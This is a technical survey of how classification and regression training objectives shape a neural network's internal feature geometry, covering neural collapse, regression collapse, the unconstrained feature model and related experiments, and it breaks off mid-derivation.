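# Classification and Regression Objectives: Whether They Produce Different Internal Geometry, and When Findings Carry Over

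## Discrete and continuous targets, and what internal geometry means

Classification assigns an input to one of several categories, and regression predicts one or more numbers. A neural network can learn either task from labelled examples. The layers that process the input can be identical for both tasks, as can the training procedure, which adjusts the network's weights step by step to reduce a loss, a measure of how far the predictions are from the labels. The tasks differ in their labels, their loss, and usually the size of the last layer.

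Each layer between input and output turns an example into a vector of numbers. Over a whole dataset, these vectors form a cloud of points, and researchers call the shape of that cloud the network's internal geometry. In a classifier, the points may form separate clumps, one per category, while in a regression network they may lie along a line. Researchers use both mathematics and experiments to study how general this contrast is and which part of the training produces it.

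### A feature extractor and a linear output layer

Most networks for either task have the same two parts. Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, write the whole network as

$$f(x) = W\,h(x) + b$$

Here $x$ is the input and $h$ is the feature extractor, which contains all the nonlinear layers. Its result $h(x)$ is a vector of $d$ numbers, the features of $x$. Earlier layers also have features, but "features" alone means the vector just before the output. The matrix $W$ holds the output weights, with one row for each of the $n$ outputs, and $b$ is a constant offset. Usually $n$ is far smaller than $d$. When there is one output, $W$ is a single row $w$, and the prediction depends only on how far the features lie along the direction of $w$. Moving the features at right angles to $w$ does not change the prediction.

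For a numerical target $y$ the usual loss is squared error. Over $M$ training examples, Andriopoulos and colleagues minimise

$$\frac{1}{2M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\lVert W h(x_i)+b-y_i\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\left(\lVert\theta\rVert^2+\lVert W\rVert^2\right)$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights inside $h$. The second term is weight decay, a penalty on the size of the weights, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

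For a categorical target the network has one output per class. The outputs are scores $s = Wh(x)+b$, and a function named softmax turns them into probabilities, $p_c = e^{s_c}/\sum_k e^{s_k}$. The label is a one-hot vector $t$: as *Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025) defines it, the entry for the right category is 1 and every other entry is 0. The usual loss is cross-entropy,

$$-\sum_c t_c \ln p_c$$

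which comes down to minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct class, since all other terms vanish. Weight decay can join it in the same way.

Each loss corresponds to a statistical assumption. As *Body Part Regression for CT Images* (2021) explains, minimising squared error gives the most likely parameters if the errors follow a Gaussian distribution. Minimising cross-entropy does the same if the label is drawn at random from the categories with the predicted probabilities.

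Cross-entropy and squared error have gradients of the same form with respect to the features. For a single example, the gradient is $W^{\top}(\text{prediction}-\text{target})$, where the prediction is $p$ for cross-entropy and $Wh(x)+b$ for squared error, so it is always a linear combination of the rows of $W$. With a single output, the gradients for all examples lie along the same line. With $C$ classes, they can span up to $C-1$ independent directions, one fewer than the number of classes because the entries of $\text{prediction}-\text{target}$ sum to zero. The features' actual movement is more complicated because all inputs share the weights inside $h$, but this difference in the number of directions is a simple reason to suspect that the choice of task affects how the features are arranged.

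### One set of photographs, three labels

Photographs of faces are a good running example because the same picture can be used for every version of the task. In *AgeDB* (2017), Moschoglou, Papaioannou and colleagues present 16,488 photographs of 568 well-known people, each labeled with the person's identity and age in years, from 1 to 101. One shows Frank Sinatra at 56.

| Labelling | Target for that photograph | Outputs | Usual loss |
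|---|---|---|---|
| Age in years | the number 56 | 1 | squared error |
| Age bracket | ten entries, with a 1 in the eighth place (51–60) | 10 | cross-entropy |
| Identity | 568 entries, with a 1 in Sinatra's place | 568 | cross-entropy |

Binning means cutting a continuous target into intervals and training a network to predict the interval. Moschoglou and colleagues used ten age bins to train a model of facial ageing. Their bins range from four years wide at the young end to thirty at the old end, so people of 20 and 21 fall into different classes while people of 71 and 100 share one. Narrower bins reduce the rounding error, and *Improving Deep Regression with Ordinal Entropy* (2023) includes a proof that it can be made arbitrarily small. Sometimes, though, only coarse labels are available. The Adience collection, described on the page *Unfiltered faces for gender and age classification*,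 has 26,580 photographs in eight age groups with gaps between some of them, such as between 25–32 and 38–43.

Unlike both age labels, identity has no order. It also conflicts with them, because the average person in AgeDB appears at ages that span 50.3 years. Photographs of an actor at 25 and at 75 have the same identity label but very different ages. Training a network to identify people favors placing the two photographs together, while training it to estimate age favors keeping them apart.

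### Three changes at once

Moving from regression to classification usually changes the label encoding, the loss and the number of outputs at once. For example, in *DEX*, an influential age estimator, Rothe, Timofte and Van Gool (2015) trained two versions of the same image network, VGG-16, on faces. The regression version had one output neuron. For the classification version, they rounded ages to whole years and used 101 neurons, one for each age from 0 to 100.

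One-hot labels discard the distance between ages. As numbers, 56 is close to 55 and far from 20, but any two different one-hot vectors are $\sqrt{2}$ apart. Cross-entropy does not restore the distance. Suppose the correct age is 56, and the network gives it a probability of 0.1 and places the remaining 0.9 on one wrong age. The loss is $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.3$ whether that wrong age is 55 or 20. Half the squared error, by contrast, is 0.5 for a guess of 55 and 648 for a guess of 20. Cross-entropy therefore does not reward the order of the ages, but a classifier's features may still preserve it, because faces of neighbouring ages look alike and pass through the same extractor.

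The three changes do not have to go together. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026), a set of tutorials, notes that one can train a classifier by regressing the one-hot vectors with squared error. It still recommends cross-entropy, because squared error on softmax probabilities trains more slowly when the network is confidently wrong and the gradient nearly vanishes. Squared error on the raw scores avoids that problem, and Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, cite work in which squared error classifies about as well as cross-entropy. Training classifiers with both losses lets an experimenter change the loss while keeping the one-hot labels and the number of outputs fixed. The usual comparison, between regression with squared error and classification with cross-entropy, does not allow this.

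Paplhám and Franc (2023), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Age Estimation*, complain that new methods often change several parts of the system at once, so nobody can tell which change helped. They trained ResNet-50 with the same data and preprocessing throughout, and changed only the output layer and the loss. This design is much cleaner than most, but its comparison of plain regression with cross-entropy still makes the three changes together.

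Their results on AgeDB depend on the network's starting weights. From random weights, the average error was 7.65 years with cross-entropy and 7.60 with regression. Starting from weights trained on ImageNet, a general collection of images, regression did better, at 6.54 years against 7.20. After further training on IMDB-WIKI, a large set of celebrity photographs with ages, cross-entropy did better, at 5.81 against 6.23. That further training used cross-entropy, which may have given the classifiers an advantage. Rothe and colleagues had found a similar reversal on another set of faces. Regression had the lower error without the celebrity photographs, at 5.01 years against 7.22, and the higher error with them, at 3.53 against 3.35.

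Error figures of this kind are weak evidence about geometry. In the *DEX* experiment without the celebrity photographs, the classifier's error fell from 7.22 years to 6.08 when Rothe and colleagues replaced the most probable age with the probability-weighted average of all 101 ages, even though the features were unchanged. Conversely, networks with identical predictions can have quite different features. For any invertible matrix $A$, replacing $h$ with $Ah$ and $W$ with $WA^{-1}$ leaves the product $Wh$ unchanged but can stretch the features greatly in one direction and flatten them in another. Weight decay narrows the possibilities, because some of these equivalent solutions need larger weights than others.

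### What geometry covers

The simplest geometric facts about a set of features are the distances and angles between them. In the face example, the distances show whether photographs of 30-year-olds are closer to those of 35-year-olds than to those of 70-year-olds, or whether the average features of 568 people are all equally far apart.

The number of dimensions the features fill can mean two things. It can be the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains them, or the dimension of the curved surface they lie on, which may be lower. For example, an arc drawn on paper needs a two-dimensional plane to contain it, but one number can specify a point's position along it.

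Another property is order, or ordinality, which holds when inputs with close targets have close features. A further property is whether the points form separate clusters or one continuous band. These two properties can vary independently. For example, ten age brackets might produce ten tight clusters in a row from youngest to oldest, or ten clusters at equal distances from each other, with no ordering by age.

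Zhang, Kawaguchi and Yao (2024), in *Deep Regression Representation Learning with Topology*, argue that classification pulls together features of the same class and pushes different classes apart, which leaves the representation in disconnected pieces. Regression, in their account, yields a connected representation whose order follows the target. They rely on earlier work for both claims, but their own plots show that the connected representation need not be a thin band. They trained a ResNet-50 to estimate the distance of each pixel from the camera and reduced its last hidden layer to three units so that they could plot the features directly. Although this distance is a single number, the features lay on a surface whose dimension varied from place to place between 1 and 3.

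Rangamani and Unal likewise expect the two kinds of model to learn "different solution geometries", because their features fill different numbers of dimensions at the end of training. Late in training, a classifier can reach neural collapse, where each class shrinks to a point and the features for $C$ classes fill $C-1$ dimensions. In neural regression collapse, the counterpart for regression, the features fill as many dimensions as the target has. For AgeDB, that would mean 567 dimensions for identity, nine for the ten age brackets and one for age in years. These predictions apply only to networks that have reached the collapsed state.

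### Three ways to measure it

A linear probe is a linear model fitted to a network's frozen features to test whether some quantity can be read from them. Rangamani and Unal fitted one at each layer of a network trained to predict age from faces, and compared each probe's error with the whole network's. Where the two errors are close, a weighted sum of that layer's features is already enough to predict age.

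Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similar two sets of features are for the same inputs. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed it for comparing networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. The rows of $X$ and $Y$ hold the two sets, with the average subtracted from each column. CKA is the cosine of the angle between their matrices of pairwise similarities, $K = XX^{\top}$ and $L = YY^{\top}$, which equals $\langle K,L\rangle/(\lVert K\rVert\,\lVert L\rVert)$. The score runs from 0 to 1, and rotating the features or rescaling them all by one factor does not change it, as the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) notes. Rangamani and Unal use the targets themselves as one of the two sets.

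Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the possibly curved surface where the features lie. The surface of a sphere, for example, has intrinsic dimension 2 because latitude and longitude locate any point on it, even though the sphere sits in three-dimensional space. A common estimator, TwoNN, divides each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to the nearest. In $m$ dimensions, the share of points whose ratio exceeds $\mu$ is $\mu^{-m}$, and solving for $m$ gives the formula in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026). The dimension is 1 if half the ratios exceed 2, and about 2 if half exceed 1.41.

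Such estimates can reveal structure that linear estimates miss. *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* reports that in trained networks the intrinsic dimension is orders of magnitude smaller than the number of units in a layer, and that it rises through the early layers and then falls towards the output. Linear estimates did not show this, including those from principal component analysis, which finds the flat subspace that best fits the data.

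### Two questions

Whether classification and regression objectives produce different geometry could easily depend on the layer and the measure. For example, the geometry might differ only at the last layer, or it might differ in dimension but not in order.

The other question is what a result about one kind of task lets us conclude about the other. This matters because researchers often study whichever task is easier to analyse. Squared error is convenient for theory because, for fixed features, it gives an exact formula for the best output weights, which cross-entropy in general does not. According to Zhang and colleagues, most work on learned representations has focused on classification. *Regression as Classification* (Stewart, Bach and colleagues, 2022) observes that practitioners often recast a regression problem as classification because it performs better. The paper tries to explain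 why using two-layer networks, chosen because they can be described completely with mathematics.

Some results about classification also hold for regression. In their analysis of regression, Andriopoulos and colleagues used a lemma from a paper on classification with balanced classes and squared error. They could do this because the lemma holds for regression targets as well as one-hot labels. An experimental finding about a classifier's features is not guaranteed to hold for regression.

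## The last layers of a classifier

A classifier often labels all its training examples correctly long before training stops. The weights keep changing because the correct class still has a probability below 1, which keeps the cross-entropy above zero. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) studied this late period and found that the features and the output weights move towards one very regular arrangement. They named the process neural collapse.

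### Four conditions

Suppose each of $C$ classes has the same number of training examples. Let $\mu_c$ be the average feature vector of class $c$, $\mu_G$ the average over all examples, and $m_c=\mu_c-\mu_G$ the centred class mean. Papyan and colleagues describe the collapsed state by four conditions, which hold exactly only in the limit of endless training.

Variation within each class vanishes:

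$$\Sigma_W=\text{average of }(h-\mu_c)(h-\mu_c)^{\top}\;\to\;0$$

where the average runs over all examples, each compared with the mean of its own class. In a network trained to identify people, every training photograph of Frank Sinatra would end up with the same features, whatever his age in it. Researchers usually measure this spread relative to the spread between class means, because shrinking all features by one factor would also reduce $\Sigma_W$.

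The class means form a simplex. The centred means all have the same length, and any two of them satisfy

$$\cos(m_c,m_{c'})\;\to\;-\frac{1}{C-1}$$

The value follows from the centring. If the class means are scaled to length 1 and their common cosine is $a$, their sum has squared length $C+C(C-1)a$. Centred means of equal-sized classes sum to zero, so $a=-1/(C-1)$. No set of $C$ unit vectors can have a lower average pairwise cosine, because the squared length of their sum would then be negative, so the simplex spreads the classes as widely as possible.

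The output weights align with the class means. If $M$ is the matrix with the $m_c$ as columns,

$$\frac{W^{\top}}{\lVert W\rVert}-\frac{M}{\lVert M\rVert}\;\to\;0$$

Each row $w_c$ of the output weights then points in the direction of $m_c$, with the same scaling factor for every class.

Finally, the network's decision reduces to picking the nearest class mean:

$$\arg\max_c\,(w_c\cdot h+b_c)\;\to\;\arg\min_c\,\lVert h-\mu_c\rVert$$

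The squared distance $\lVert h-\mu_c\rVert^2$ equals $\lVert h-\mu_G\rVert^2-2\,m_c\cdot(h-\mu_G)+\lVert m_c\rVert^2$. When the centred means $m_c$ have equal lengths, as they do in a simplex, only the middle term differs between classes, so the nearest mean is the one with the largest $m_c\cdot(h-\mu_G)$. Aligned weights with suitable offsets rank the classes in the same order. Papyan and colleagues proved that alignment and the nearest-mean rule both follow once the features have collapsed to a simplex, provided the output weights are optimal for those features. Their proof covers squared error and the weights that plain gradient descent approaches under cross-entropy.

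### Three classes

With three classes the cosine is $-1/2$, so the centred means sit at 120 degrees to one another. In suitable coordinates they are

$$m_1=(1,\,0),\qquad m_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad m_3=\left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

and every pair is $\sqrt3$ apart. Three classes need only a plane, even if the network has thousands of features.

Let the output weights be $\gamma$ times these vectors. An example of class 1 then has scores $\gamma$, $-\gamma/2$ and $-\gamma/2$, and softmax gives the correct class a probability of $1/(1+2e^{-3\gamma/2})$. For $\gamma=4$ this is about 0.995. Increasing $\gamma$ always lowers the loss further, so without weight decay $\gamma$ would keep growing. The boundaries between the classes are three rays from the centre, each 60 degrees from the two nearest means.

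If the three classes are young, middle-aged and old faces, the triangle places the young faces exactly as far from the old as from the middle-aged. Features that kept the order of the ages would place the middle-aged group between the other two. The means of the ten age brackets in AgeDB would also be equally spaced, at 96.4 degrees to one another. For its 568 identities, the angle would be 90.1 degrees.

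### The discovery, and the layers below

Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks on seven image datasets: MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN, STL-10 and ImageNet. They used three families of networks, VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, at depths suited to each dataset. They trained for 300 epochs on ImageNet and 350 on the others. In every combination they plotted, the measures of collapse moved towards their limits and continued to do so after the training error was nearly zero.

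The conditions of these experiments favoured collapse. Papyan and colleagues used datasets with classes of equal size, or reduced the classes until they were equal. They applied weight decay throughout and did not use data augmentation, the common practice of training on randomly altered copies of each image.

Later researchers took the same measurements in earlier layers. Rangamani and Unal define collapse for any layer. One of their conditions is that assigning each input to the nearest class mean in that layer is about as accurate as using the whole network. According to the review of this work in *Unpacking Softmax* (2025), some collapse appears in intermediate layers of various architectures and usually grows with depth. The spread within classes shrinks mainly in the shallower layers, while the angles between class means widen steadily with depth. On easy datasets, collapse may need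 only the first few layers. But the pattern varies across architectures, and researchers have not yet established the conditions for it.

### A model in which the features are free

Most of the theory uses a drastic simplification, the unconstrained feature model. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, credit its introduction to Mixon and colleagues, among others. The model drops the feature extractor and treats the feature vector $h_i$ of each training example as a free variable. Training then means choosing the vectors $h_i$ and the output weights $W$ together to minimise

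$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{loss}(Wh_i,\,y_i)+\frac{\lambda_W}{2}\lVert W\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda_H}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert h_i\rVert^2$$

where $N$ is the number of examples. The penalty on the features stands in for the weight decay on the missing layers.

For fixed $W$, all examples of a class have the same loss as a function of their features. With cross-entropy and the penalty, this function is convex and has a single minimum, so all examples of the class end up with the same features and variation within the class disappears.

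Deriving the simplex takes a few more steps. Once each class is a single point, the scores form a $C\times C$ table $S$ with one column per class. The loss depends only on $S$. For a given $S$, the smallest possible penalty on weights and features is proportional to the sum of the singular values of $S$, which is a convex function of $S$. The total objective, the loss plus this smallest penalty, is then also convex in $S$, so its value at an average of several tables is never above the average of its values at those tables.

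With equal class sizes, renaming the classes rearranges $S$ but does not change the value of the objective. Averaging the best table over all possible renamings does not raise the objective, and the averaged table has one value on the diagonal and one other value everywhere else. Adding a constant to all scores of an example does not change the softmax output, so the best such table has columns that sum to zero. This makes $S$ proportional to $I-\frac1C\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. Splitting this table into the $W$ and features with the smallest penalty gives aligned weights and means. The inner products of the means are proportional to $1-1/C$ for a class with itself and $-1/C$ for two different classes, so the ratio of the second to the first is $-1/(C-1)$. The argument needs at least $C-1$ feature dimensions and a penalty weak enough that the features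 do not all shrink to zero.

This result comes mostly from the symmetry between class names. The model does not encode that the bracket 41–50 is next to 51–60, so no pair of brackets can end up closer than another. Squared error on one-hot labels has the same symmetry, and its optima in the model are also collapsed.

### What the model leaves out

The model has no input data, so it predicts the same simplex whether photographs are labelled correctly or have randomly shuffled labels. It also separates two nearly identical faces, aged 50 and 51, as easily as it separates a child's face from a pensioner's. In a real network, moving the features of the two similar faces far apart requires a function that changes steeply between the two images.

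Súkeník and colleagues describe two such criticisms of the model. The first is that gradient training moves features differently in the model than in a full network. The second is that the best solutions may also differ, because how hard it is to produce a set of features depends on the data, and a simple penalty on the features' length does not capture this.

Their result answers part of the second criticism. They analysed ResNets and transformers with weight decay and layer normalisation, a step that rescales the features of each example. They proved that, for almost any inputs, the best possible weights give approximately collapsed features, and that the collapse gets closer to exact as the network gets deeper. In the limit of infinite depth, the full problem becomes equivalent to an unconstrained feature model. Their experiments with images and text also showed more collapse in deeper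 networks. However, the theorem does not show that training finds the best possible weights.

*CÆNL* (2026) describes less favourable results from other extensions of the model. In earlier work on versions with several layers, the optimal features sometimes have lower rank and fill fewer than $C-1$ dimensions. In Hong and Ling's analysis of shallow networks, collapse depends on the strength of the class signal in the data relative to the noise. So the model is a reasonable guide to very deep networks at their optimum but a much weaker one to small networks.

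### Unequal classes and too many classes

When some classes have far more examples than others, renaming the classes changes the loss, and the simplex is no longer the solution. The examples in each class still shrink towards a point, but the points are not equally far apart. According to *Unpacking Softmax*, several small classes can merge into a single point when they have fewer examples than some threshold, which is called minority collapse.

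In the model, this merging results from a trade-off between the penalty and the loss. Separating two rare classes requires larger weights and features, which are penalized in full, but it reduces the loss only through the few examples of those classes. Below some number of examples, the separation increases the penalty more than it reduces the loss. A network trained on age brackets with very few photographs of people over 80 could lose the distinction between its oldest brackets in this way.

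A simplex of $C$ classes also needs at least $C-1$ feature dimensions, as *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) makes explicit. If four classes have only two dimensions, their evenly spaced means form a square, so each class has two neighbours at 90 degrees and one opposite at 180. Each class can still shrink to a point, but some pairs must be closer than others. In the symmetric model, every choice of neighbours is equally good, but in a real network the similarity of the inputs could determine which classes become neighbours.

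Language models are the main example. They predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, usually far more than the number of features. There is also no single correct label, since the same opening words can continue in many ways. Súkeník and colleagues cite work that handles this by treating the labels as random, but their own theorem assumes that identical contexts always have the same label, which is not true of ordinary text. The exact simplex is therefore the wrong prediction for a language model, even though its training uses cross-entropy over discrete classes.

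### When collapse does not appear

Recent experiments show that collapse depends on details of training unrelated to the task. Rupa (2026), in *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, trained small networks on three of the image collections from the 2020 work. With cross-entropy and Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size, a network labelled every training example correctly from the tenth pass onward. After 600 passes, its ratio of within-class to between-class spread was still above 0.076, while Rupa's threshold for collapse was 0.01. The ratio reached 0.01 only when Rupa switched to squared error partway through training. Too much weight decay also prevented collapse, and Rupa avoided data augmentation because it increases the spread within classes.

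In *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison of about 3,900 training runs. They found that weight decay was necessary for clear collapse within a practical training time, and that the way an optimiser applies it also matters. Adam adds the decay term to the gradient before rescaling, while its variant AdamW shrinks the weights directly in a separate step. For a ResNet on FashionMNIST, the mismatch between output weights and class means ended at 0.29 with Adam and 0.78 with AdamW.

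The sum of the rows of $W$ is part of the explanation. In the collapsed state this sum must be zero, because the rows are proportional to centred means, which sum to zero. The cross-entropy gradient does not change the sum, because the entries of $\text{prediction}-\text{target}$ add up to zero. Under ordinary gradient descent, weight decay therefore shrinks the sum exponentially. If an optimiser rescales each entry of the gradient, the changes to the rows no longer cancel, so every step can push the sum away from zero. Zhao and colleagues proved that under a simplified version of AdamW, the sum settles at a nonzero value.

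Zhao and colleagues also compared Adam and AdamW using the run of each that had the best-aligned weights. The within-class measure was 0.01 for AdamW and 0.04 for Adam, and the deviation from a simplex was 0.14 for AdamW and 0.23 for Adam. The features had therefore collapsed at least as far with AdamW as with Adam, although AdamW's output weights remained misaligned. This does not contradict the proof by Papyan and colleagues, which assumes output weights that AdamW need not reach.

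Zhao and colleagues warn that the measures never reach zero in practice, so any cut-off for collapse is a choice. They also found that the nearest-mean rule held whenever training accuracy approached 100%, whether or not the features had collapsed, so the rule is poor evidence for the other conditions.

All these measurements use training examples. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) confirmed the 2020 finding on training data, but reported that the features of test images did not collapse in a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* argues more broadly that inspecting feature layers in deep networks and the visual cortex does not support the collapse hypothesis. As a general claim, this is hard to reconcile with the 2020 measurements, but it makes sense if many networks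 in ordinary use never reach the collapsed state.

### Stretching near class boundaries

A different theory describes what happens to inputs that fall between classes. In *Category learning in deep neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal consider overlapping classes, where some inputs are ambiguous. They average the cross-entropy over the whole input distribution instead of a finite training set, and add a little noise to the network's activity.

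Suppose that one number $x$ describes the relevant variation between inputs, such as the position of an image in a gradual transition from a handwritten 4 to a 9. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal compare two sensitivities. One measures how quickly the class probabilities change with $x$:

$$F_{\text{cat}}(x)=\sum_y\frac{P'(y\mid x)^2}{P(y\mid x)}$$

The other, $F_{\text{code}}(x)$, measures how strongly the features respond to a small change in $x$, relative to the noise. For a wide layer with little noise, the features lose approximately

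$$\frac12\int\frac{F_{\text{cat}}(x)}{F_{\text{code}}(x)}\,P(x)\,dx$$

of the information about the class. Minimising cross-entropy reduces this loss, so $F_{\text{code}}$ should be large wherever $F_{\text{cat}}$ is. The class probabilities change fastest near a boundary. A small step in $x$ therefore moves the features a long way there, while the same step deep inside a class hardly moves them.

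For two bell-shaped classes with means at $-1$ and $1$ and standard deviation 1, $F_{\text{cat}}$ falls from 1 at the boundary, $x=0$, to 0.42 at the centre of either class and 0.07 at $x=2$. If the classes have different widths, the peak shifts slightly from the boundary towards the wider class.

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal tested the prediction on MNIST with a network of two hidden layers. They built a series of 31 images that change gradually from a 4 into a 9 and measured the last hidden layer's sensitivity along the series. After training, sensitivity was greatest where the predicted digit switched from 4 to 9. A deeper network gave the same result, as did a series from 1 to 7.

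In a fully collapsed network, the features would stay at the mean for 4 through the first part of the series, then jump to the mean for 9. This is an extreme form of stretching, in which the features don't respond to differences within a class. Collapse conflicts with minimizing cross-entropy when images are ambiguous. If an image is equally likely to be a 4 or a 9, average cross-entropy is lowest when the network gives both equal probability, but features at either class mean would make it nearly certain of one. In the three-class triangle, the midpoint of a side gives two classes equal scores and the third a lower one, so ambiguous examples belong along the sides. Collapse instead requires every training example, including the ambiguous ones, to be at a corner.

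The two theories also differ about how the classes are arranged. Neural collapse predicts the distance between every pair of class means, while the analysis of category learning predicts only where the features are more or less sensitive to changes in the input. A network trained on age brackets could fit the second theory and still keep the brackets in order from youngest to oldest, with features that change quickly near the ages that divide the brackets and slowly between them.

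## The last layers of a regression network

A regression network has no classes, and its training examples may all have different targets, so there are no class means for the features to shrink towards. Andriopoulos and colleagues, who introduced neural regression collapse, studied the subspace that the features span. Late in training, this subspace has about $n$ dimensions, where $n$ is the number of outputs, and the arrangement of the output weights within it depends on how the targets vary.

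### Three conditions

Let $M$ be the number of training examples and $\bar y$ the average target. The target covariance is

$$\Sigma=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}(y_i-\bar y)(y_i-\bar y)^{\top}$$

The diagonal of the target covariance matrix holds the variance of each target component, and the other entries measure how pairs of components vary together. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_1\ge\dots\ge\lambda_n$ are the variances of the targets along $n$ perpendicular directions. Let $\tilde h_i$ be the features of example $i$, scaled to length 1.

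The features fall into the subspace of their own top $n$ principal components, the perpendicular directions along which they vary most:

$$\text{NRC1}=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\lVert\tilde h_i-P_{\text{PCA}}\,\tilde h_i\rVert^2\;\to\;0$$

where $P_{\text{PCA}}$ projects a vector onto that subspace. They also fall into the span of the output weights, the subspace that contains the $n$ rows of $W$:

$$\text{NRC2}=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\lVert\tilde h_i-P_{W}\,\tilde h_i\rVert^2\;\to\;0$$

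Finally, the inner products between the rows of $W$ take a form that depends on the square root of the target covariance. For some constant $\gamma$ between 0 and $\lambda_n$,

$$\text{NRC3}=\left\lVert\frac{WW^{\top}}{\lVert WW^{\top}\rVert}-\frac{\Sigma^{1/2}-\sqrt{\gamma}\,I}{\lVert\Sigma^{1/2}-\sqrt{\gamma}\,I\rVert}\right\rVert^2\;\to\;0$$

NRC1 and NRC2 measure the share of the features' squared length that lies outside the subspace, so they range from 0 to 1. With two outputs and 256-dimensional features, vectors in random directions would score about 0.99.

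The matrix $\Sigma^{1/2}$ has the same directions as $\Sigma$, with standard deviations in place of variances. Suppose two target components each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.6. Then

$$\Sigma^{1/2}\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.949&0.316\\0.316&0.949\end{pmatrix}$$

When $\gamma$ is close to zero, the cosine between the two rows of $W$ is $0.316/0.949=1/3$, an angle of 70.5 degrees. When $\gamma=0.1$, the diagonal entries fall to 0.632 and the angle narrows to 60 degrees. If the components are uncorrelated, the rows are at right angles for any $\gamma$. In a classifier's simplex, by contrast, the angles depend only on the number of classes.

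### Six datasets

Andriopoulos and colleagues trained networks on six datasets. Swimmer, Reacher and Hopper come from the MuJoCo physics simulator. For these, the network receives the state of a simulated robot and learns to copy the torques an expert controller applied to its joints. The two CARLA datasets come from a driving simulator, and UTKFace contains photographs of faces with ages from 1 to 116. Rangamani and Unal later used most of the same data to study deeper layers.

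| Dataset | Target | $n$ | Andriopoulos and colleagues | Rangamani and Unal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | joint torques | 2 | 4 layers, 1,000 examples | 8 layers, 1,000 examples |
| Reacher | joint torques | 2 | 4 layers, 1,000 examples | 8 layers, 1,000 examples |
| Hopper | joint torques | 3 | 4 layers, 10,000 examples | 8 layers, 5,000 examples |
| CARLA 1D | speed | 1 | ResNet18, 600,000 images | not used |
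| CARLA 2D | speed, steering angle | 2 | ResNet18, 600,000 images | ResNet18, 50,000 images |
| UTKFace | age | 1 | ResNet34, 25,000 images | ResNet34, 25,000 images |
| SGEMM | four run times of a graphics-chip program | 4 | not used | 8 layers, 240,000 examples |

Andriopoulos and colleagues found that NRC1 and NRC2 fell towards zero in all six of their datasets. The first $n$ principal components soon accounted for almost all of the features' variance. NRC3 also fell in the four datasets with more than one output. It is uninformative when there is a single output, because $WW^{\top}$ is then one number and NRC3 is always zero.

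The evidence for NRC3 is weaker than for the other two. Andriopoulos and colleagues chose $\gamma$ after training to minimise NRC3 for the final weights. With two outputs, $WW^{\top}$ has three independent entries. Normalising removes one degree of freedom and fitting $\gamma$ removes another, so only one number remains to test. Hopper has three outputs, so four numbers remain.

As in the original experiments on classifiers, the training setup favoured collapse. The Reacher networks were trained for 1.5 million passes through their 1,000 examples, and the weight decay on the robot data was between 0.0015 and 0.01. When Andriopoulos and colleagues reduced the weight decay to zero, the features no longer collapsed. A small positive value restored all three conditions. They concluded that the collapse comes from regularisation rather than from regression alone.

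### Three targets on a line

The unconstrained feature model, which treats each example's features as free variables, explains both results. For regression, Andriopoulos and colleagues minimise

$$\frac{1}{2M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\lVert Wh_i+b-y_i\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda_H}{2M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\lVert h_i\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda_W}{2}\lVert W\rVert^2$$

With a single target, $W$ is one row $w$, and a short calculation gives the solution. The best offset $b$ is the average target $\bar y$. Any part of $h_i$ at right angles to $w$ adds to the penalty without changing the prediction, so the best features lie along $w$. For fixed $w$ they are

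$$h_i=\frac{y_i-\bar y}{\lVert w\rVert^2+\lambda_H}\,w^{\top}$$

Substituting this back leaves a function of $s=\lVert w\rVert^2$ alone,

$$\frac12\left(\frac{\sigma^2\lambda_H}{s+\lambda_H}+\lambda_W s\right)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the targets. Its minimum is at $s=\sigma\sqrt{\lambda_H/\lambda_W}-\lambda_H$, as long as this is positive.

Suppose the targets 1, 2 and 3 occur equally often and both penalties are 0.1. The targets have mean 2 and standard deviation $\sigma=\sqrt{2/3}\approx0.816$, so $\lVert w\rVert^2\approx0.716$. The features lie on a line at about $-1.04$, 0 and 1.04. The predictions are about 1.12, 2 and 2.88, so each deviation from the mean shrinks to about 0.88 of its true size. The mean squared error is 0.01, which is exactly $\lambda_W\lambda_H$.

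A collapsed classifier would place the features of three classes named 1, 2 and 3 at the corners of an equilateral triangle. On the regression line, target 1 is twice as far from 3 as from 2. The distance from the centre is proportional to $|y_i-\bar y|$, so target 2, the mean, lies at the centre. When the targets are ages, the features of a child and a pensioner lie at opposite ends of the line, with everyone else's between them in order of age.

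In both arrangements, all examples with the same target have the same features, so a collapsed age-regression network would discard everything about a 40-year-old's face except the age.

When the penalties vanish, a classifier's scores grow without limit, but a regression network's optimal solutions can still have finite size because overshooting the target increases the error.

### The general solution

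For any number of targets, Theorem 4.1 of Andriopoulos and colleagues gives every optimal solution. Let $Y-\bar Y$ be the matrix with the deviations $y_i-\bar y$ as columns, and define

$$c=\lambda_W\lambda_H,\qquad A=\Sigma^{1/2}-\sqrt{c}\,I$$

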